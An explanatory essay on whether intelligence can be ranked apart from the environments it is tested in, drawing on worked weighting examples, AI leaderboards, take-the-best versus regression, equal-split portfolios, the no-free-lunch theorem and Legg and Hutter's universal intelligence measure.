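# Can general intelligence be ranked independently of the environments it is tested in?

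## What it means to rank agents without naming an environment

Ranking intelligence means ordering agents from more to less intelligent by how well they do at something. Psychologists rank people by IQ tests, chess federations rank players by results, and testing companies rank AI models on leaderboards. People then use these rankings outside the tests that produced them. An employer uses an exam mark to predict how a candidate will handle work the exam did not cover, and a buyer of AI software uses a leaderboard in much the same way. This is safe only if the ranking depends on the agents alone, or at least stays the same in the new setting.

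The best-known attempt to define intelligence without tying it to a single setting is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, a shorter paper on the same idea, explains that the range is wide because an intelligent agent has to deal with possibilities that nobody can wholly anticipate, so coping with one fixed and known environment is not enough. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) counts this definition among those closest to consensus. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) criticizes it, and doubts whether psychology, engineering and philosophy can agree on any definition that is free of context. Anyone applying Legg and Hutter's definition still has to decide which environments belong in the range and how much each one counts.

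### What belongs to the environment

An agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions or answers. People, simple decision rules, chess programs and language models (AI models that learn from text and answer in text) are all agents. The environment is everything outside the agent that affects its score. A Go player's environment includes the opponent. A forecaster's environment includes the measurements available and the number of past cases to learn from.

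The scoring rule is also part of the environment, though it is easier to overlook. Anthropic's guide to testing AI systems, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, describes how the company's model Opus 4.5 handled a flight-booking problem in a simulated customer-service test. The model found a loophole in the policy and came up with a better solution for the user, but the test as written counted this as a failure. A different rule would have counted the same behaviour as a success. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, explains in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* how it scores one of its tests of office automation. A model gets zero for a task if it breaks any guardrail (a condition that must stay true throughout), however many of the objectives it has completed. If the testers dropped that rule, a cautious model and a bold one could swap places in the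 ranking.

The harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions, can belong to either the environment or the agent. In one test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis allows each model up to 500 turns per task, with a tool for running code and no internet access. More turns or internet access would make a different environment. Anthropic instead treats the harness as part of the agent, pointing out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the harness and the model together. A company choosing between two finished products can do the same, since it is comparing each model and harness as a unit. But anyone who wants to call one model more intelligent than another has to count the harness as environment, because the same model may later run in a different harness.

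### Three agents in three environments

Suppose agents A, B and C score between 0 and 1 in each of three environments. The last two columns show their average scores under two different sets of weights.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Equal weights | Weights 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.567 | 0.77 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.68 |
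| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.53 |

A scores above B in environment 1 and below B in the other two, which is a ranking reversal. Putting the agents in a single order requires a weighting, which is a set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1 and set how much each environment counts. An agent's overall score is then w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃, where each s is its score in one environment and each w is that environment's weight. B ranks above A with equal weights, but A ranks above B with weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, even though the agents and their scores in the first three columns are unchanged.

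A's overall score minus B's is 0.2w₁ − 0.1w₂ − 0.3w₃. Because the weights sum to 1, this is positive exactly when w₁ is greater than 1/3 + (2/3)w₃. So B leads whenever w₁ is below 1/3, and A leads whenever it is above 0.6. Between those values, the ranking depends on how the remaining weight is split between environments 2 and 3. The right weights can't be derived from the scores and have to come from elsewhere, such as a buyer's needs or a theory about which environments matter.

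C, by contrast, scores below both A and B in every environment, so no weighting ranks it above either. One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment considered and better in at least one, so A and B both dominate C. Two agents keep the same order under every weighting that gives each environment some weight exactly when one dominates the other. If each beats the other somewhere, putting nearly all the weight on an environment where one agent wins will rank that agent higher. Dominance still depends on which environments are considered. If a fourth were added in which C scored 0.8 and the others 0.3, C would no longer be dominated, and it would rank first with enough weight on that environment.

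Real leaderboards use the same arithmetic. The current index from Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), and each category counts for 25%. In September 2026, an earlier version ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first overall and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second, although Astra led Fable by 33.2% to 26.2% on one component, a test of reasoning over long professional documents (Artificial Analysis, 2026). When Artificial Analysis changed the set of tests again for the next version, the two models tied at 53. Equal category weights are a sensible convention, but a firm that mostly works with long documents has no particular reason to adopt them.

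Even with the weights fixed, the order of A and B can depend on the scoring rule. This example treats each environment as a single task and each score as the chance of success on one independent attempt. Anthropic describes two ways of scoring repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which for a success rate p is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed, or pᵏ. With three attempts and equal weights, B leads A by 0.94 to 0.81 on pass@3, while A leads B by 0.32 to 0.27 on pass^3. Cubing shrinks a middling success rate much more than a high one, so A's 0.9 in environment 1 outweighs B's steadier record on pass^3. Neither rule is correct for every use, and Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users need the same result every time.

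C stays last under both rules, and under any other rule that turns a higher success rate into a higher score. Dominance needs only the order of the scores within each environment. A weighted average also needs the sizes of the gaps, because it trades a gain in one environment against a loss in another, and those sizes are much harder to justify than the order. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, makes a related point about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. A higher score is fair evidence that one model is better at the underlying skill, but it seldom shows how much better.

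Researchers often compare whole lists of agents using a rank correlation, which measures how far two rankings agree on a scale from −1 (exact reverse order) to 1 (same order). The common version, Spearman's, is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of agents and d is the difference between an agent's two positions. Environments 2 and 3 both give the order B, A, C, so their rank correlation is 1. Environment 1 gives A, B, C, and its correlation with environment 2 is 0.5. A high value can mislead someone who only wants the best agent. If two tests rank fifty agents identically except for swapping the top two, the rank correlation is still 0.9999.

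A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system learned from and the cases it meets later. Suppose that environment 1 resembles what all three agents learned from and environment 3 does not. Every agent does worse after the shift, but only A and B change places; C drops from 0.6 to 0.1 and remains last. Evidence that scores fell is therefore not yet evidence that the order changed, or vice versa. The size of a shift also depends on the agent. If two models learned from different material, a new test may resemble what one learned from more than what the other did, and the gap between their scores will reflect preparation as well as ability.

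### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who says that A is more intelligent than B "whatever the environment" could mean several things, and the evidence needed differs for each.

In the strongest sense, ranking agent A above agent B means that A does at least as well as B in every possible environment and better in some. No agent can dominate another in this way if the two behave differently. If A and B make different choices in some situation, there is a possible environment that leads to that situation and gives its only reward for B's choice, so B does better there. A claim of dominance must therefore be restricted to certain environments, and how informative it is depends on which ones are included.

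A person can instead accept that reversals happen and hold that one weighting of environments should be preferred to the others. Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence does this by taking a weighted average over every computable environment. The result is a complete order, so any two agents can be compared. The main question is whether anything other than taste justifies the chosen weights, because the ranking can depend heavily on them, as A and B in the table show.

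The claim that agents differ along a general factor is statistical. Researchers give many tests to many agents and look for a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores. Psychologists have found one in human test results, and others have since found one in AI benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this kind of summary to football ability. Zinedine Zidane was better than an average professional, who is better than an average child on the playground, but overall football ability is a messy mixture of speed, vision and ball control that varies with context. A ranking along a general factor can likewise be real and still have exceptions on particular tests. The ranking describes the agents and tests in the data, and applying it to others requires further argument.

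The most modest claim is that A beats B across the environments people care about. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* moves toward this with separate indexes for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own choice and weighting of tests. Sometimes the list of environments is short enough that weights are unnecessary. A buyer with no use for environment 1 can rank B above A without averaging, because B wins in both remaining environments. Testers can check such a claim directly, but it may no longer hold when the buyer's needs change.

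If anyone could show that one agent dominates another in every environment, that would settle their order under every weighting and rule out a reversal on any shorter list of environments. The other claims support each other much less. A general factor among today's language models does not determine a weighting over all computable environments, and an agent that leads under such a weighting may not lead on the few tasks a hospital wants done. An agent with a perfect record on those tasks could still fall behind on the next one.

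### Simon's scissors

In *Invariants of Human Behavior*, Herbert Simon (1990) compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors whose blades are the structure of the task environment and the computational capabilities of the actor. Scissors need both blades to cut, so a description of the agent is only half of what is needed to explain its behaviour. Simon and Allen Newell had made a similar point about prediction in 1972, in a passage quoted in *Embodying Bounded Rationality*. They wrote that a theory of thinking cannot predict behaviour unless it analyses both the task environment and the limits on the agent's adaptation to it. An AI leaderboard lists models, but every score on it came from a model working with particular data, under a particular scoring rule and in a particular harness. The leaderboard alone does not show how much of the order would remain if testers changed those conditions.

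Todd and Gigerenzer (2007), in *Environments That Make Us Smart*, use organ donation to show that the same decision rule can give nearly opposite results in two environments. By their figures, 28% of Americans are potential donors, compared with 99.9% of the French. They argue that most people in both countries follow the same rule, which is to stick with the default. The default is to donate in France but not in most American states, so the gap need not come from differences in attitudes or knowledge, where a psychologist might look for the cause. They and their colleagues built the study of ecological rationality on this idea. It holds that a decision method is good or bad only relative to the structure of the environment in which someone uses it. Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, contrasts this view with older theories, which judged rationality by internal consistency rather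 than by how well a method functions in the world.

Simon's scissors metaphor does not settle how much the mind and the environment each contribute to behaviour. In *A double-edged metaphor*, Petracca finds three versions of it in Simon's work. In one, behaviour comes from a limited mind adapting to its task; in another, the mind's limits explain most of the behaviour; in the third, the environment does. A believer in general intelligence can accept the metaphor and still expect a more capable mind to do better in nearly every environment. Ecological rationality instead implies that a method using less information and computation will sometimes outperform one using more, and its supporters have tested this by comparing simple rules with regression.

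## Simple decision rules against regression and optimisation

A heuristic is a simple decision rule that deliberately ignores some of the available information. Decision theorists used to think heuristics saved effort but reduced accuracy. One textbook called a rule of this kind "naively simple" and predicted that it would rarely pass a test of reasonableness. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (1996) that the textbook reported no such test, so they ran one.

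Many of these tests have compared simple decision rules with multiple regression, which weights each piece of information so that the weighted sum fits past cases as closely as possible. In these tests, an environment consists of the objects to compare, the facts known about them, and the number of past cases a method can learn from.

### Take-the-best on a pair of German cities

In Gigerenzer and Goldstein's task, the goal was to say which of two German cities is larger, given nine yes-or-no facts, or cues, about each. The cities were the 83 with more than 100,000 inhabitants. A cue's validity is R/(R + W), where R and W are the numbers of right and wrong answers it produces over all pairs in which one city has the feature and the other lacks it. The cue "has a major-league soccer team" has a validity of 0.87, because the city with the team is larger in 87% of such pairs.

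Their rule, take-the-best, has four steps:

1. Put the cues in order of validity.
2. Compare the two cities on the first cue.
3. If only one of them has the feature, stop and choose that city.
4. Otherwise move to the next cue, and guess if none is left.

For Hamburg and Cologne, the cues look like this:

| Cue | Validity | Hamburg | Cologne |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 1.00 | no | no |
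| Former exposition site | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Major-league soccer team | 0.87 | yes | yes |
| On the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | yes | yes |
| State capital | 0.77 | yes | no |
| One-letter licence plate | 0.75 | no | yes |
| University | 0.71 | yes | yes |
| In the industrial belt | 0.56 | no | no |
| In former East Germany | 0.51 | no | no |

The first four cues don't distinguish Hamburg from Cologne. The fifth does, so take-the-best stops there and picks Hamburg, which is the larger city (about 1.65 million inhabitants against 0.95 million). The licence plate favours Cologne, but take-the-best stops before reaching that cue. Someone who counted the yes answers would find five for each city and have to guess. Take-the-best also makes mistakes. It picks Stuttgart over Essen because only Stuttgart has a major-league team, although Essen is larger.

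The full version of take-the-best adds a first step: if a person has heard of only one of the two cities, choose that one. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people whose knowledge ranged from none of the cities and facts to all of them, and averaged the results. Take-the-best answered 65.8% of the questions correctly and regression 65.7%, although only regression had used the actual populations to set its weights.

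They also tried a variant called Take The Last, which begins with whichever cue settled the previous question. In an early run it beat the other rules by about 10 percentage points. The researchers had presented the pairs in a fixed sequence, starting with the largest city against all the others, so a cue that had just pointed to the right city was likely to do so again. When they shuffled the pairs and changed nothing else, Take The Last scored 64.5%, slightly below take-the-best.

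### The contest over twenty environments

One set of cities is a narrow basis for any ranking, so in 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein repeated the comparison on 20 datasets (described in Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008, *One-Reason Decision Making*). The quantities to predict included house prices, professors' salaries, rainfall, obesity at 18 and drop-out rates in Chicago high schools. The datasets had between 11 and 395 objects and between 3 and 19 cues. The researchers trained each method on half of the objects, then scored it on that half (fitting) and on the other half (prediction).

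Two further rules took part. Dawes's rule, also known as tallying, counts the cues for and against each object and gives them all the same weight. Minimalist works like take-the-best but looks at the cues in random order. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Précis of Simple heuristics that make us smart*, give the averages:

| Method | Cues used on average | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
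|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Dawes's rule | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression ranks first on known data but third on new data, behind two rules it had beaten on the known data. Minimalist is last both times. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.4, so how well each method fitted known data would have been a poor guide to which one to use on new data. When Gigerenzer's group asked audiences of experienced decision theorists to guess the outcome, the theorists typically expected take-the-best to trail regression by 5 to 10 points, and nobody guessed that it would win.

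The three-point gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since *Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reports 95% confidence intervals of no more than 0.4 points. Ten of the datasets came from a textbook on applied regression, so it is hard to argue that the researchers picked problems unsuited to that method. There are still two reasons for caution. The researchers converted numerical cues to yes or no by splitting them at the median, which suits take-the-best and deprives regression of the size of each difference. The figures are also averages that weight every dataset equally, so regression may have done better on some of them.

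Take-the-best did not beat every complex method either. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that in a later comparison on the same datasets, a Bayesian network predicted best, with take-the-best within three percentage points of it. The network estimates which cues depend on which and can need days of computing time. Naive Bayes, which takes less computation and treats the cues as independent once the answer is known, came between the two.

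In 2003, Nick Chater and colleagues tested take-the-best against stronger competitors, again on the German cities: a three-layer neural network, two methods that compare a new case with stored examples, and a program that builds decision trees. All were small by today's standards. Gigerenzer and Brighton report that take-the-best matched or beat all of them when the methods were trained on up to 40% of the cities. With more training data, the complex methods outperformed it.

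Brighton later found a flaw in how Chater's team had scored the methods. They had tested each method on all the cities, including those it had learned from, which rewards memorising. When Brighton scored only unseen cities, take-the-best led at every size of training set. An analysis of 20 datasets found the same result in most of them. This is good evidence that take-the-best can compete with other methods besides regression. The two sides ranked the same agents differently on the same cities because they disagreed about which answers should count.

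### Bias, variance and noise

The usual explanation is that a method which fits past cases closely also fits their accidents. Statisticians call this overfitting, and they make it precise by splitting a method's expected squared error into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise

Given many different samples of the same size, the method would learn a slightly different pattern from each. Bias is the difference between the true pattern and the average of the learned ones. Variance is how widely the learned patterns scatter around their average. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

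A small example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 10. One forecaster always answers 9, which gives a bias of 1, no variance, and a squared error of 1. Another answers with the average of the available measurements, each equally likely to be 8 or 12. This forecaster has no bias, so the expected squared error equals the variance, which is 4 with one measurement, 1 with four and 0.4 with ten. The first forecaster is therefore better with up to three measurements, the two tie at four, and the second is better with more, so their ranking depends on how much data is available.

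Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same point with London's daily mean temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials, from degree 1 (a straight line) to degree 12, to random samples of 30 days. Polynomials of higher degree are more flexible, and they fit the sampled days more closely. On other days of the year, the error first fell and then rose as the degree increased, and it was lowest at degree 4.

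Nobody knows the true pattern behind real temperatures, so bias and variance can't be measured separately. Gigerenzer and Brighton therefore invented a place whose temperatures follow a curve of degree 3 plus noise. Curves of degree 1 and 2 are biased because they can't take the right shape. Curves of degree 3 or more are unbiased, but their variance grows with each added degree. As expected, the curve of degree 3 predicted best. More surprisingly, the biased curve of degree 2 predicted better than the unbiased curve of degree 10.

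Take-the-best has an advantage because its variance is low. It evaluates each cue separately and never estimates how the cues depend on one another. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested this with a "greedy" variant, which orders the cues by how useful each one is after the earlier cues have failed to decide. That order is more sensible in principle and fits known data better, but on new German cities the greedy variant did worse than take-the-best and about as badly as the machine-learning methods. The cues were correlated, by up to 0.54, but ignoring these dependencies still improved predictions because the samples were too small to estimate them well.

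Small samples and noisy observations should therefore favour simple rules. Some evidence comes from retail, where many managers treat a customer as inactive after nine months without a purchase. Gigerenzer and Brighton report a study in which this rule predicted inactive customers more accurately than a statistical model of customer behaviour.

### When later cues cannot change the answer

In some environments, ignoring the later cues also does not reduce accuracy. Suppose a linear rule gives four yes-or-no cues the weights 8, 4, 2 and 1, and scores each object by adding up the weights of its "yes" cues. If two objects first differ on the second cue, one of them moves ahead by 4. The remaining cues can give the other object at most 2 + 1 = 3, so they can't close the gap. The same holds wherever the first difference occurs, because 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. Take-the-best,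 using the same cue order, therefore makes the same choices as the linear rule.

Weights are noncompensatory if each one exceeds the sum of all later ones. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the second and third cues together outweigh the first, so a rule that stops at the first cue on which the options differ will sometimes disagree with the weighted sum. Gigerenzer and colleagues found noncompensatory weights in only 4 of the 20 environments. The condition explains why take-the-best could do as well as a linear rule in those four, but most of its success must have another cause.

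The condition also assumes that the right order of cues is known, but a real agent has to learn it. Gigerenzer and Brighton found that take-the-best did worse than its greedy variant in an artificial environment with uncorrelated cues and noncompensatory weights. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it had higher variance. It did better than the greedy variant in another environment, where every cue was as closely related to the answer as possible and the cues differed in how often they separated two objects. So even if a rule provably can represent the truth in some environment, it may still fail to learn it from a small sample.

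Şimşek, in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013), looked for three helpful structures in a larger collection of 51 natural environments: noncompensatory weights, dominance (here between options across cues instead of agents across environments), and cumulative dominance, which is a weaker condition than dominance. One option cumulatively dominates another if its running total never falls behind when the cues are added in order of weight, largest first. For example, if option X has the first and third of three features and option Y has only the second, the running totals are 1, 1, 2 for X and 0, 1, 1 for Y. X then scores higher under any positive weights that don't increase down the list, so we don't need to know their exact values.

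All three structures turned out to be common, which allowed simple rules to match the accuracy of a linear rule and occasionally exceed it. This suggests that the original 20 datasets weren't unusual. The earlier averages might lead one to expect simple rules to win more often, but these structures usually produce a tie.

Regression does best under roughly the opposite conditions: many past cases for each cue, little noise, and several cues that matter about equally. Early work on tallying, summarised by Gigerenzer and Brighton, found that equal weights did well against regression when the cues explained no more than half of the variation in the outcome, when there were ten or fewer objects per cue, and when the cues were correlated. Outside these rough limits, estimating the weights is more likely to be worth the effort.

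The number of cues also affects which rule does better. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a proof that tallying makes no mistakes if it can use every possible cue that is right more often than wrong, because the cues make up for one another's errors. Take-the-best, which decides on one good reason, gains little from more cues once its first few are good. So when many cues are available, tallying can beat take-the-best, even though it combines them very crudely.

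### The equal split against optimised portfolios

Simple rules have also been compared with optimisation in finance. An investor with N assets to choose from can put 1/N of the money into each, which requires no data. The main alternative is the mean-variance method, which dates back to work by the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952. It finds the best split for an investor who cares only about a portfolio's average return and variance. The method needs estimates of each asset's expected return and variance, and of how each pair of assets moves together, which makes 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. Markowitz himself used the equal split for his retirement savings, according to Gigerenzer and Brighton.

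*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven datasets of monthly returns. The models included the original mean-variance method and many refinements designed to cope with estimation errors. Each strategy was scored on months whose returns had not been used to choose its portfolio, using three measures. The Sharpe ratio is the portfolio's return above that of a safe investment, divided by the variability of that excess return. The certainty-equivalent return is the safe return that an investor would accept in exchange for the risky portfolio. Turnover is the amount of trading the strategy requires.

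None of the 14 models was consistently better than 1/N on any of these measures, but this doesn't mean that 1/N ranked first on all of them. According to Gigerenzer and Brighton's summary of the study, it ranked first of the 15 strategies on certainty-equivalent return, but second on turnover and fifth on the Sharpe ratio.

DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated how much data the mean-variance method would need before it could be expected to overtake 1/N. With figures typical of the US stock market, it would need around 3,000 months (250 years) for 25 assets and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50. In *1/N*, an earlier draft of the paper, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2006) note that investors usually work with 60 or 120 months.

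An example in the draft shows why the method needs so much data. Two assets both have a true expected return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best split is half and half. Suppose the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. The optimal weights are then proportional to 9 − 0.99 × 8 = 1.08 for the first asset and 8 − 0.99 × 9 = −0.91 for the second. Scaled to add up to 100%, they become 635% and −535%. Because of an error of one percentage point, the investor would borrow and sell more than five times their wealth in one asset to buy an almost identical one. The error doesn't affect the equal split, which doesn't depend on the estimate.

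Defenders of optimisation can cite the same study, which presents 1/N as a benchmark and expressly does not recommend it as a strategy. The draft concludes that optimisation should win when there are many months of data, few assets, and a best possible portfolio that is much better than the equal split. Defenders can also fairly object that seven datasets are a small sample of investment problems, especially since three of them are built around portfolios sorted by the same two characteristics, company size and book-to-market value.

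Kirby and Ostdiek argued that the comparison put the mean-variance method at a disadvantage by setting its target return too high, which led to extreme positions. When they set the target to match the expected return of 1/N, the method beat 1/N on most of the datasets, but the advantage did not reliably hold after trading costs.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They again found no strategy that beat 1/N on every dataset, but more strategies now beat it on at least one. They attribute this to more volatile markets. Three of their six datasets show how much the ranking of strategies can change. The figures are monthly Sharpe ratios after trading costs. The minimum-variance strategy ignores expected returns and only tries to reduce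 risk.

| Dataset | 1/N | Mean-variance | Minimum variance | Mean-variance with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US industries | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Portfolios sorted by company size and value, plus the market | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| The same, plus three factor portfolios | 0.19 | 0.42 | −0.33 | 0.69 |

The last column scores the mean-variance method on the same months it was fitted to, where it wins easily in every row. On unseen months, the methods rank differently in each dataset. 1/N is first among industries, last in the second row and in the middle in the third. Some of the gaps are too small to be reliable, such as the one between 1/N and minimum variance among industries. But minimum variance falls from clearly ahead of 1/N to far behind it when the investor gets three more portfolios to choose from.

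The ranking also depends on the scoring rule. In the bottom row, mean-variance has more than twice the Sharpe ratio of 1/N but a lower certainty-equivalent return (0.34% a month against 0.80%). An investor could reasonably prefer either strategy on that dataset, depending on which measure better reflects their goals.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Parpart, Jones and Love deny that throwing information away can be a good idea in itself. In Bayesian statistics, an agent starts with a prior, a set of expectations held before seeing the data, and adjusts it as data come in. A strong prior takes a lot of data to shift. Parpart and colleagues proved that Bayesian inference reduces to tallying or take-the-best when certain priors become infinitely strong, so that no amount of data can shift them.

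Their derivation of tallying starts from ridge regression, a variant of regression that penalises large weights. It chooses the weights w that minimise

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

where X holds the cue values, y the outcomes, and θ is the size of the penalty. With θ at zero, this is ordinary regression. A positive θ has the same effect as a prior expectation that the weights lie close to zero, with θ = σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the noise and η² is the variance of the prior. A small η means a strong prior.

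Parpart and colleagues also assume that the agent already knows which way each cue points, then let η shrink towards zero. All the weights shrink, but the ratios between them approach 1. The overall size of the weights doesn't affect which of two options is judged larger, because that depends only on which option the weighted sum favours. In the limit, the rule is therefore tallying, which gives every cue the same weight. For take-the-best, they use a different prior, which suppresses information in the data about dependencies between cues, and a decision step that follows the strongest single cue.

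This puts heuristics at one end of a scale and regression at the other, with every strength of prior in between. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole scale on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest, using training sets of 10, 20 and (where the data allowed) 115 comparisons. In every dataset, a prior of intermediate strength performed best. They conclude that heuristics do well because their built-in assumptions are roughly true of many environments, and that giving information less weight is better than ignoring it.

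Two of their other results show how easily the earlier ranking could change. When they gave both methods the direction of each cue in advance, ordinary regression beat tallying. Tallying won only when the methods also had to learn the directions, because regression could then get some of them wrong. On the house-price dataset, take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100.

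Gigerenzer and Brighton had written that in cases where less is more, a mind would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no time or effort. That is now hard to maintain as a general claim, because take-the-best beat only the particular complex methods it faced, and a better complex method was available on the same data. The older claim that success depends on the match between method and environment still holds, because a prior is an assumption about the environment, and the best strength for that prior differs between environments. The tests show that some intermediate strength beats both extremes in each dataset, but not that any single strength does so in all 20. An agent would need such a strength to dominate the others.

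### Choosing the right rule

A believer in general intelligence could reply that take-the-best, regression and the equal split are tools, and that the intelligent agent is the one that knows when to use each. An agent that always chose correctly would score as well in each environment as the best of its tools for that environment. In the earlier example of three environments, an agent that used A's method in environment 1 and B's in the other two would score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, and would dominate both A and B.

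The agent dominates B only if it always picks the better method. Suppose it picks the better method with probability q and the worse one otherwise. In environment 3 it scores 0.5q + 0.2(1 − q), which is below B's 0.5 unless q is 1. With equal weights on the three environments, however, its average score exceeds B's once q is above two thirds. An agent that sometimes chooses wrongly can therefore still be very useful, but its ranking again depends on the weights.

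People can learn which decision rule suits an environment, at least when someone tells them whether they were right. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe an experiment by Rieskamp and Otto in which participants played bank consultants and used six cues to judge which of two companies was more creditworthy. They received no feedback for the first 24 pairs. After that, one group received feedback that agreed with take-the-best in about 90% of cases, while the other group's feedback agreed equally often with a weighted sum. Choices consistent with take-the-best became more common in the first group and less common in the second. Participants learned this without anyone explaining how the environments differed, but they needed a long run of similar cases from an unchanging environment, with the correct answer after each.

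An agent's knowledge sometimes limits which heuristics it can use. Gigerenzer and Brighton give the example of a visitor to Wimbledon in 2003 who has heard of Andy Roddick but not of his opponent, Tommy Robredo. The visitor can bet on the familiar name but can't use take-the-best, which requires facts about both players. Gigerenzer and Brighton add that nobody fully understands how the mind selects a heuristic.

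Without feedback, the agent has to recognise the environment from its features. It can count its past cases and its cues, so it can easily follow a policy such as "keep it simple until there are ten cases per cue". The amount of noise is harder to judge. To find out whether the weights are noncompensatory, the agent must first estimate them, which is the work that take-the-best avoids.

An agent could try several methods on past data and keep the winner, as many statisticians do. That choice is also an inference from a limited sample, so it has its own variance. When there are few cases, the winner may just have been lucky, and that is also when choosing a simple rule matters most. For example, an investor who tests 14 portfolio models on ten years of returns may pick one that did well by chance.

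Agents that choose between methods can also differ in where they learned to choose. An agent trained on small, noisy datasets would tend to choose simple rules, and one trained on large, clean datasets would tend to choose regression. Each would probably outperform the other on the kind of data it was trained on. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that no way of choosing can outperform the others on average if every possible environment counts equally.

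## Averaging over every possible environment

David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorem for learning in 1996, and a year later he and William Macready published a version for search and optimisation. In the learning version, an agent sees the correct answers for some cases and is scored only on its predictions for the rest. All learning methods have the same average score over every possible assignment of answers to cases, with equal weight on each assignment.

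A three-day weather forecast is small enough to write out in full. Each day is dry (0) or wet (1), and an agent sees the first two days and predicts the third. One agent predicts that the third day will be like the second, and another predicts the opposite.

| Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | "Same as day 2" | "Opposite of day 2" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
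| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each agent is right in four of the eight sequences, and no agent could do better. Whatever happened on the first two days, exactly two sequences fit, one ending dry and one ending wet, so any prediction is right in one and wrong in the other. The same argument applies to larger problems. An agent that has seen 98 of 100 labels and found a rule that fits them all still averages 50% on the last two.

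Equal weights therefore favour no environment, but they also rank all agents equally. Real weather tends to persist. If the third day matches the second 70% of the time, the first agent scores 70% and the second 30%.

The usual reply to the theorem is that real environments are not a uniform sample of the possible ones. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) makes this precise. Almost all possible sets of labels have no pattern. Short programs are so few that fewer than one in a million label sequences can be compressed by more than 20 bits, whereas real data usually compress much further. Goldblum and colleagues also found that neural networks favour simple data even before training, and that networks designed for images could compress data from unrelated fields. One learner can therefore suit many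 real problems, although it has no advantage on average across all possible ones.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) argues that many standard learning methods use a model as well as data, where a model is a set of assumptions that the user supplies for the problem at hand. Such a method can be justified relative to its model, meaning that it will predict well if the assumptions are good. This avoids the conclusion that all methods are equally unjustified. But it doesn't rank methods independently of their environments, because the model is itself an assumption about the environment, much like the priors behind heuristics.

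Equal weights also have a simpler problem. There are infinitely many possible environments, and infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1, so an average that includes them all has to weight some more than others.

### Weighting environments by simplicity

Legg and Hutter's proposal in *Universal Intelligence* is to give simple environments more weight. Their measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

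where the sum runs over all computable environments, and the symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent: any rule that turns the history of observations, rewards and actions so far into a next action.
- μ is an environment. It is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward. Environments may be random, as long as their probabilities are computable.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, which lies between 0 and 1.
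- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen universal computer, the reference machine.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one 1/2,048.

The limit of 1 on total reward avoids the need to choose a rate for discounting later rewards. Legg and Hutter describe one agent that quickly earns 0.9 per cycle and keeps doing so, and another that explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but the totals are equal after 640 cycles and the explorer leads from then on. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but each rate would give a different definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never sum to more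 than 1, so each environment has its own balance between early and late rewards.

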